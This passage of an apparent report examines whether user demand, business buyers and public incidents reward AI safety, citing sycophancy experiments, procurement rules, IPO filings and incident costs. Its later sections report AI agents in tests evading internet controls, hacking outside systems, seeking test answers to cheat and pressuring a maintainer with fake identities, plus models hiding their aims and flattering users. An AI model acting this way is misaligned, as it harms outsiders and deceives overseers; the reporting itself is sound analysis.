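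They also suggest why users might not punish sycophancy. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users are aware that models flatter them. Yet participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. People can know that chatbots flatter in general and still miss the flattery, and the harm it does, when a chatbot agrees with them about their own quarrel.

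Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people discuss a personal matter with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, then choose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice. However, participants gave up nothing by choosing, and they chose after only a short conversation.

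The harm from sycophancy may appear later. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic version of a chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral version. The difference was small, and users of the sycophantic version spent no less time with other people. But they consistently rated the chatbot as more helpful, so a developer relying on their ratings would have kept it as it was.

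Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite preference. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 kinds, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing a sum with someone else. Some participants decided alone, some consulted an ordinary chatbot, and some consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's first inclination than one that didn't. The gap was 59 points for the more sycophantic chatbot.

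Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot in a later task. Conlon and Schwardmann carried out this choice for some participants. The difference in requests is only marginally significant, and all three effects are small. Participants were 5.6 points more likely to ask for GPT-5.2 again than for the older GPT-4o, so capability affected demand considerably more than sycophancy did.

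The experiment also complicates the claim that sycophancy is harmful. Advice from the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite inclinations closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation, although 82% of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted it would drive them apart. Extra sycophancy removed nearly all of this benefit, but it did not leave people further apart than those who had no advice. Most of the decisions were impersonal, though, and people may want something different from a chatbot just after falling out with a friend.

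In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy above agreement, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter heavily, and an ordinary version with no special instructions. Each of 200 participants discussed three policy questions with one version. On five-point scales, participants rated the accurate version 0.8 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. The flattering versions did no better than the ordinary one.

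In a separate test, Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly argue for wrong answers. The accurate version ended with the right answer on 82% of the questions, the ordinary one on 60% and the heavily flattering one on 9%. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the version that best withstood this pressure, but they never rated the answers to these factual questions. Naveed and Fain also did not test whether participants minded the disagreement itself or only how the chatbot expressed it. If tone was the problem, a developer could fix it without making the model less accurate.

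These results conflict less than they first appear to. Users seem to want roughly as much agreement as current chatbots give them. They rate a model lower when it challenges them more than that, and gain little or nothing from one that flatters them further. This fits the complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise suggest that current models may be close to the level users like best. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found that all of them favored the user's side, with no significant trend since 2024. On this evidence, consumer choice limits sycophancy, but at a level well above what would be best for accuracy.

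Developers also learn what users like from preference data, in which people compare two answers and pick the better one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three such datasets, including one from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Training on such data therefore does not necessarily teach a model to flatter indiscriminately.

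None of these experiments measures whether users still like a chatbot after learning that it was wrong. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a trial that would do so. They planned to show 800 people AI answers that were right or wrong and that agreed or disagreed with the participants' own. Some participants would learn the truth before rating the answer, and others only afterward. A large difference between the groups would mean that users rate flattery lower once they can recognize it. The registration contains no results.

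### Paying for safety

Users can rate a product highly without paying anything, so researchers sometimes ask them to bid for it instead. The researchers then draw a price at random. Anyone who bid at least that much buys the product at that price, and everyone else buys nothing. Because the bid doesn't affect the price, people have no reason to understate or overstate what the product is worth to them.

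*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) uses bids to measure trust in an AI tool. Participants bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that pays $0.50 if they succeed. Someone who bids $0.25 presumably expects to succeed at least half the time, so a fall in bids after the tool makes mistakes would be a small market penalty for unreliability. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people bid for weekly subscriptions to four AI assistants after talking with each.

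*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) comes closest to a market for certification. Participants bid for a label that reveals which AI systems have poor data security, and buying it removes the security risk in the next round. A real certificate would be worth less, because the certifier can make mistakes and a developer can prepare for the test. These experiments also put a price on reliability, a personal assistant and privacy, all of which benefit the buyer. A bid for one of them is weak evidence of what a company would pay for an AI agent that is less likely to harm strangers.

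Other researchers use conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two imaginary options whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature matters. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), respondents compare hiring systems that differ in whether they wrongly reject 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants and in whether a person or the AI makes the decision. This measures how many errors people would accept in return for human involvement. Outside the experiment, the employer buys the hiring system, and applicants can at most decline to apply. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has respondents choose between proposed rules, some meant to protect people from AI harms and others to promote innovation. Respondents can choose protection without giving up anything themselves.

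People's choices between values can be unstable even when no price is attached. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) asked 1,789 American adults to choose between pairs of five values for AI, including safety and helpfulness, and showed every pair twice in opposite orders. The 1,649 people kept in the analysis made the same choice both times in about 79% of cases. They took longer on pairs where they switched, which suggests they were nearly indifferent. A modest difference in price or convenience could probably decide such cases.

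People also may not reward the qualities they say they want. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, but their own participants rated the accurate chatbot lowest. The survey and the experiment involved different people, and the accurate chatbot may have seemed cold. Still, the contrast is a reason to give less weight to buyers' promises to pay for safety until they have tried the safer product and seen its price.

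### Language models as developers, users and regulators

Researchers can't randomly assign countries strict or lax regulators to see how their AI companies respond, so some have had language models play all the parts. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), three AI agents act as a regulator, a developer and a user, and respond to different payoffs and scenarios. In the simulations, the developer and the regulator were more likely to behave well when the user trusted them fully. Conditional trust seemed to encourage them to defect by neglecting safety or oversight for their own gain, even though they could lose the user's trust by doing so.

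The finding that wary customers made developers worse may be evidence against market pressure, but it may equally reflect how the models read the instructions. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) gives the models a scenario in which a careful developer "potentially falls behind competitors" and a user who rejects new AI systems avoids uncertainty. A language model trained on many stories about technology races may simply continue this one. It also has no investors and loses nothing if its imaginary company fails.

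That paper also adds commentators who investigate the developer's claims, which gives the user a source of information besides the developer and the regulator. The addition is sensible because the penalty calculations depend heavily on the fraction of harm that is discovered. But the researchers choose how much an investigation costs and what it can uncover, which a real market would have to determine.

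### Contracts, reputations and courts

El and Zou based their test for false sales claims on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices in the United States. Their simulated market used the law's definition of deception but had no enforcement. Customers never received the watch case, so they could not return it or warn others that it wasn't silicone. The seller had no reputation to protect and met each customer only once. A false claim therefore carried no penalty, but the models still made few of them.

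Researchers could easily add a penalty to the training, for example by taking away a model's wins whenever a checker catches a false claim. Varying the penalty and the chance of detection would show how large each must be to keep a model honest while it competes, at least in a small simulated market. The experiment would not show whether a sales manager would report the false claims, or whether a court would hold the developer or the seller responsible.

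The experiments on people also don't show how companies choose AI systems. A participant who prefers the flattering chatbot has used it for minutes or, at most, three weeks, and does not have to explain the choice to anyone. A company that buys an AI system for its staff can demand test results before it pays, write penalties into the contract and refuse to renew. It also has more to lose, because its customers may sue it if the system makes a mistake.

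## What business buyers say they want and what they buy

AI suppliers often say that safety helps them win business customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that his company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to enterprises, because "Businesses value trust and reliability". Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* says that "people do not use technology they do not trust". Both companies sell AI to the businesses they describe, so their claims need checking against other evidence.

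### What firms say holds them back

Statistical offices, which don't sell AI, ask businesses why they don't use it. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys enterprises with ten or more employees. Those that considered AI but don't use it choose their reasons from a list that includes high costs, lack of expertise, incompatible systems, poor data, privacy concerns, ethical considerations and unclear legal consequences, such as liability for damage. Lack of expertise has been the most common answer. In the winter of 2023–24, the US Census Bureau added questions about AI to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses. Businesses with no plans to use AI mostly said that it did not apply to their work.

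Privacy and liability are safety concerns of a sort, because a leak or a lawsuit would hurt the firm itself. But Eurostat's list has no option for a system that exceeds its instructions, so a firm worried about that would have to tick something vaguer. Both surveys are also about why firms stay out of AI altogether, so they are little help in understanding how a firm that has decided to buy chooses between two suppliers, and ticking a box doesn't commit a firm to anything. Surveys by vendors, investors and consultancies cover the choice of supplier more often, but many of the sponsors sell a remedy for the worries they report.

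### What an auditable product contains

Since a buyer cannot inspect a neural network for safety, it usually asks for controls around the network and documents about the seller.

An action log records what an AI agent read, changed and sent, so that staff can reconstruct a failure. Access limits restrict which files and accounts the agent can reach and how much money it can use, which limits the damage it can do. An approval step requires the agent to wait for a person's consent before taking actions such as making a payment or deleting a database. These controls affect what the system does even if the model stays the same.

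Contract terms affect AI behavior less directly. Data terms set how long the supplier may keep the customer's documents and whether it may train on them. An indemnity is the supplier's promise to cover certain losses, such as the cost of a copyright claim over something the model wrote. It gives the supplier, which is best placed to prevent those losses, a reason to do so, but only for the kinds of claim the contract names.

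Certification is less direct evidence of how a product behaves. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, describes how an organization should manage AI: who is responsible, how staff assess risks, and how they monitor and correct problems. An outside auditor checks the organization against the standard. The certificate covers the management system, not the behavior of any model, so two certified suppliers could sell agents with very different failure rates. Among its voluntary commitments to the US government, Microsoft (2023) promised to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to attest to this to its customers. This assurance is weaker still because the seller vouches for its own compliance.

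A buyer might ask for a control, such as an approval step, and then not use it because it takes too much time. If an agent requests approval 200 times a day and each proper check takes two minutes, one employee would spend six hours and forty minutes a day checking, which may be most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### One purchase under federal rules

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two linked memoranda for US government agencies. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, covers buying AI, and M-25-21 covers using it. Both would apply to an agency that buys an AI agent to sort applications for disability benefits.

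The agency must decide whether this use is "high-impact", meaning that the system's output would be a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Sorting benefit applications probably qualifies. The agency then tells bidders that the use is high-impact and, where it can, tests their products itself before choosing one.

The agency's contract must bar the supplier from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without explicit consent, provide for continued testing, and require the supplier to give notice before adding new AI features. Notice is important because an AI company can update its product overnight, and the agency's earlier tests may then no longer apply.

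Before the agent handles real applications, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Once the agent is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it, make sure people can intervene, and give rejected applicants a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the agent, although its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

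Much of this protects the applicants, who are not the customer. A government has legal duties to them, but a private employer buying software to screen job applications has less reason to pay for an appeals process. The checks are also much better at finding errors than at catching a model that behaves well only when it detects the agency's tests.

### What Anthropic's customers pay for

Anthropic is the best available test of whether safety wins business customers, because it advertises its safety research and sells mostly to companies. PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, put enterprise revenue at 80% of the company's total in June 2026. An Anthropic information sheet for enterprises presents its researchers as the people who keep AI "a reliable and beneficial tool", but sales material naturally emphasizes such a feature. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is better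 evidence, because investors can sue over false statements in it. A company must file this form with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public.

Anthropic presents safety as a reason to buy in its IPO filing. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company describes its Claude models as built to follow written rules about safety and honesty. The company also tells investors that Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Claude Opus 5 did. It lists false answers, changing usage limits and the retirement of older models among the reasons a business might hold back. Of these, only false answers concern safety, and they are a reliability problem.

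PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as nearly $4.6 billion for 2025, twelve times the previous year's, and then $11.5 billion in a single quarter. Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year. Nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million.

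These customers could quickly cut their spending on an unsafe product. Fried notes that many pay by usage and have no multiyear commitment. Before the filing became public, PitchBook had written that enterprise customers stay because of contracts, while consumers stay out of habit. It estimated that existing customers' total spending was growing by at least 40% a year, even after accounting for those who left. If many of them were free to leave, that growth is stronger evidence of satisfaction than PitchBook's description implies.

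A few buyers hold most of the bargaining power. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reports that two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue, and 48% of revenue came through cloud partners. A customer that spends over $1 billion a year can negotiate its own safeguards, and a cloud company can refuse to list a product. The thousands of smaller buyers mostly have to accept the terms they are offered.

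### Capability, price and coding as rival explanations

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the summer of 2026. Rijo's figure of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year implies about $4.8 billion in the first quarter, so revenue rose roughly 140% in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, a rise of 45%. He attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. He writes that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

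The quality of the models can explain that change, but a reputation for safety that was much the same in spring and summer cannot. The comparison is rough, because growth of 140% a quarter could not have lasted anyway, and Mowshowitz mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Safety could also have helped Anthropic win customers without affecting how fast their spending grew. Mowshowitz mentions one problem of trust: Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, has issues with data retention, and a company's lawyers can read and reject data terms.

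Coding explains much of the spending. Rijo reports that people who use Claude's enterprise version for work other than coding cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. A company would need more than 110 of them to spend $100,000 a year. If a general reputation for safety were driving sales, legal and personnel departments might spend heavily too, because they handle confidential files. But coding agents process far more text than is needed to help someone with a letter, so the difference partly reflects how Anthropic charges.

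Price matters more to some buyers. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of the company Mill, calls the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" and considers some open-source models just as good. Yet Axios also cites data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, so many buyers were evidently paying a premium for something. Forrester, a research firm that advises such buyers, says in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that both costs and trust matter to them. It expects prices to rise because suppliers still subsidize some of the use.

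It is hard to say how much of that premium is for safety, because reliability also makes a coding agent better at its job. These figures don't show whether any customer chose a less capable model because it was easier to control, which would be clearer evidence that buyers pay for safety.

Anthropic may have its safeguards for reasons other than customer demand. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly against its shareholders' returns. Anthropic says in its registration statement that a trust with no financial stake will generally be able to elect most of the board, while the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the company is playing down how much it would sacrifice for safety. That would be understandable in a document for investors, who might see such a sacrifice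 as a loss.

Fried reports that in the first nine months of 2026, 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue came from use that violated its policies or terms of service. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some outside experts think much of this use was distillation, in which someone queries a model a huge number of times to train another. Distillation hurts Anthropic more than the public. Still, customers who misuse a product bring in revenue, and honest customers have little reason to ask a supplier to turn them away.

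### When the customer wants fewer limits

Anthropic's dispute with the US government is the clearest case of a company losing a customer over a safeguard. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

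The same government had published the careful purchasing rules of 2025. Those rules exempt national security systems, so they don't formally conflict with its position here. But in its most prominent AI purchase, the government objected to the supplier's limits and was willing to give up the product over them. The supplier was penalized for its restraint, and another that accepted the military's terms could take over the work, the kind of replacement Hendrycks expected.

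Private customers did not leave in large numbers after the government did. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the president's order, and it passed OpenAI in Ramp's data during the same months. So a company with a strong product could keep a safeguard against misuse, lose a very large customer and still grow. It is unknown whether anyone bought Claude because of the refusal. In its filing, Anthropic warns that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also tells investors its stance on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

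### What Microsoft expects buyers to want

Microsoft sells software to a large share of the world's businesses, so its plans are a clue to what those businesses will ask for next. In November 2025 it formed a team to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The team's head, Mustafa Suleyman, opened *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) by asking "what kind of AI does the world really want?" He told Albergotti (2025) that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Albergotti reported, in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

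Microsoft turned this position into rules in September 2026 by publishing a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around a rule.

Under that last rule, an agent that lacks permission to open a folder stops and leaves the job undone, while a competitor's agent that finds another way in delivers the report on time. If businesses keep buying the agent that stops, they value control for its own sake. Nobody can test this yet, because Microsoft had not used the draft code in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, although the company sells other companies'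 models too, including Anthropic's.

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told buyers that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). Companies already handle human insiders this way. For example, they restrict which accounts an accountant can reach and require a second signature on large payments, rather than relying on their judgment of the accountant's character.

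The comparison suits buyers because it replaces the question of whether the model is trustworthy, which they cannot answer, with one their security staff know how to handle. It also suits Microsoft, which sells software for managing identities and permissions. Nadella's advice is therefore good evidence that Microsoft sees a market for controls around models, but weaker evidence that customers will pay for a model that is itself less likely to misbehave.

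### Wide permissions and less review

Businesses have most eagerly bought AI that acts with less supervision. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, as a research preview in January 2026. Rijo reports that in the filing, the company describes Cowork as reading files, navigating applications and carrying out multi-step tasks autonomously. The company also says that businesses and other users adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code, its coding agent, at the same stage. An agent like this depends on access to be useful. A marketing department that lets it open the customer database and the publishing system gets more work done, but also stands to lose more from a single mistake.

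Some firms appear to skip even simple limits on AI use. An AI consultant told Axios that a client's chief financial officer had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is second-hand and the client is unnamed, so the amount may be wrong. If it is roughly right, a large company let its staff or agents use a metered service without a working cap on spending. The company could see that failure in its bill, but a missing limit on which files an agent can read might go unnoticed for years.

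Anthropic's own use of Claude is better documented. In *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), Infobae reported that each engineer's daily code output in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and that engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing. An engineer who only reviewed code could therefore spend about one forty-fifth as long on each line as a colleague spent producing it in 2024. Other AI models can do some of the checking, but they may miss the same errors as the first model.

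Nolan reports that Anthropic tells investors in the filing that it could lose visibility into its own operations, and that misbehavior by its models could undermine its safety research or introduce weaknesses into future models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also says it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in having AI improve AI. Few buyers understand these risks as well as Anthropic does, and it still accepts them to keep up. This is strong evidence for Hendrycks's view that the demand for performance outweighs the incentives for safety, at least inside an AI company. An ordinary bank or retailer is under less pressure to hand its work to AI quickly.

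### Which kinds of safety business demand reaches

Business demand clearly reaches reliability, where the buyer bears the loss and usually notices it.

Buyer demand only partly improves control of AI models. Companies will pay for logs, permissions and a way to stop an agent, because a runaway agent would damage their systems. These measures limit what a model can do without changing what it is inclined to do. According to Nolan, Anthropic tells investors that its models now get around some safety techniques more easily, partly by hiding their aims, and that it may become harder to measure how well the models are aligned. Customers know less about a model than its developer does, so they cannot demand a disposition that the developer struggles to verify.

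A business wants protection from misuse that would harm the business itself. It will insist that a supplier keep its data private and stop intruders from taking over its agents. It has much less reason to care whether the same model helps a stranger attack someone else. A powerful customer may even want a restriction removed, as the government's dispute with Anthropic shows.

Pressure from business buyers mostly cannot protect users from AI behavior that the users like. An employer might object to an assistant that flatters staff into bad decisions, but it would have to trace those decisions to the flattery. A company that offers the public a chatbot may even profit if people find it hard to stop talking to it. The harm then falls on users, who are not party to the contract, and the company is likely to act only once that harm becomes public or someone sues.

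## What public incidents cost AI companies

A public failure can hurt an AI company even if no customer enforces a contract and no victim sues. Investors may sell its shares, users may leave, and a government may choose another supplier. The cost of Google's incidents is the easiest to estimate because its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded.

### Two bad days for Alphabet

Google announced Bard, a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, in February 2023. An advertisement included an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken one in 2004. On February 8, after Reuters reported the mistake, Alphabet's shares closed 7.7% lower, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion.

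Bard was not yet open to the public, so Google had no product to withdraw. It said the mistake showed the need for rigorous testing, gave Bard to outside testers and released it six weeks later. Google's AI products still made embarrassing errors. In May 2024, its search engine's AI summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce.

In February 2024 users found that Google's Gemini, the successor to Bard, drew racially diverse German soldiers when asked for pictures of the Nazi era. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on February 22, and Alphabet's shares fell 4.4% the following Monday. Google hoped to restore the feature within weeks but took six months, while competitors continued to offer theirs. The restored version still refused to make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

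The fault came from a precaution. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Public anger can therefore lead a company to remove safeguards as well as add them.

### From a share price to a cost

A share may fall on the day of a scandal because the whole market fell, and economists use event studies to correct for this. *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns* (2015) describes the usual procedure. The researcher chooses a short window around the news and uses an earlier period, such as the previous 120 days, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is whatever that relationship fails to predict:

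abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its usual drift. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns for each day in the window.

The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell about 1.1% on the day of the Bard error. If β is 1.2 and α is zero, Alphabet should have fallen about 1.3%, so the other 6.4 points of its fall are abnormal. The same calculation gives an abnormal fall of 3.9 points for the Gemini scandal, when the index fell 0.4%.

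These are large losses, but the calculation doesn't show why investors sold. *Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) points out this drawback. One day before Alphabet's shares fell, Microsoft had presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Investors may have worried less about a wrong answer than about Google falling behind. If so, they punished Google for being slow, which gave its managers a reason to hurry.

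Microsoft's experience supports this reading. Within a week, people noticed that its Bing demonstration had also contained errors, including wrong figures from company accounts, but its shares suffered no comparable fall. Then Bing's chatbot declared its love for a reporter. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, but began to relax the limit four days later. In March it announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, so the bad publicity evidently had not kept people away and may have attracted some.

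Alphabet's shares regained their earlier level about two months after the Bard error and three weeks after the fall over Gemini. In the second case, they rose on news that Apple, still interested in Gemini despite the scandal, might license it for the iPhone. A recovery doesn't prove that a scandal cost the company nothing, because the shares might otherwise have risen further.

### Studies of AI incidents

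There is little research on average losses across many incidents, which would be more informative than two bad days. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) examined five US firms and found an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04%. The wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days.

The first figure seems too large to be a typical cost. It is nearly three times Alphabet's one-day loss over Bard, and one or two collapses can dominate the average in a sample of five. The study also found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than other firms, so some may have been in trouble before their incidents. Research on cyberattacks covers far more cases. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024), which measures abnormal returns over three-day windows, includes 126 incidents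 at 48 firms in just one subset of its data.

Large samples matter because the typical effect may be small. If an ordinary AI incident lowered a company's value by 1%, which would have cost Alphabet about $13 billion in February 2023, researchers would struggle to detect the loss. When a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2% a day, random movement over three days is about 3.5%, so an average loss of 1% would stand out clearly only after about 50 unrelated incidents.

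News of an AI incident at one company can be good for a competitor. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), a paper from the economic consultancy Brattle, gives the example of bad news about the chipmaker Intel that raises the share price of its rival AMD. If a researcher compares Intel with an index that includes AMD, Intel's loss can look larger than it was.

The method also requires a share price. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI had no listed shares when their incidents occurred, so researchers have to look for any damage in changes to their users, contracts, funding or research schedules.

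### An update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users in trials liked the update, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Users had rewarded flattery when they rated single answers, but they ridiculed it once they saw many examples together. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch.

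OpenAI lost no visible business. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the end of March and about 700 million by early August. It may have gained more users without the incident, but nobody has measured this.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. After many users protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and soon made GPT-5 warmer. It never brought back the April update, but paying customers could still use the flattering version that preceded it. OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026, when it said that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. By then, bereaved families had cited GPT-4o in lawsuits.

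### Grok and the people who were not customers

xAI seems to have lost little after much worse conduct. On July 8, 2025, its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. xAI had changed its instructions to make it less afraid of politically incorrect claims. The company stopped Grok's text posts that day and later said that the faulty code had been live for 16 hours.

xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, a day after the posts. Less than a week later, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Wired reported that officials who buy software for civilian agencies had dropped Grok from a planned deal because of the posts. If that is right, xAI lost that business only briefly, since the officials signed a deal with it in September.

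Around the start of 2026, users began asking Grok to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images, which it posted publicly. On January 9, X let only paying subscribers request images in posts, so subscribers could continue the abuse. Several days later, X announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the announcement still obtained sexualized images, even when they told it that the people pictured had not consented.

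Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. Investors were less troubled. xAI announced $20 billion in new funding on January 6, while the images were spreading, though it had presumably agreed on most of the terms earlier. SpaceX bought xAI in February, but Musk controls both companies, so the purchase is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

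The harm in both Grok incidents was highly visible, but most of the people hurt were not xAI's customers, so they had no subscription to cancel. Governments could block the product, and X changed the image feature only after some had blocked it or threatened to.

### Agents that attacked real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents caused the most serious incidents during testing. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around controls on internet access and communicated without permission. They then broke into the research systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many were trying to cheat by finding the test's answers. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional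 Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that OpenAI later discovered the agents had affected more outside organizations than it first disclosed.

OpenAI missed early warnings of the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). One of its teams noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not understand its significance. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. OpenAI received an alert on July 19 and disclosed its involvement on July 21, five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

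Safeguards that OpenAI already used might have prevented much of this. OpenAI found that the instructions and controls in ordinary ChatGPT could make such attacks more than 100 times less likely. Its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI was not running it on these tests. The company had protected its customers better than it had protected outsiders from its experiments, much as one would expect if commercial pressure had shaped its priorities.

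The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident a week later. In one cyber test, agents acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused.

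AISI stopped the runs within an hour of an alert on July 28, three days after the first of these actions, and found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' protective filters, so the test does not show what ordinary customers would have encountered. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the challenge seem impossible to solve by permitted means, but the agents sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions.

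Anthropic first responded publicly by calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, as reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It had just disclosed three incidents from tests by another partner and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In the case that concerned Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

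### What the companies changed and what it cost them

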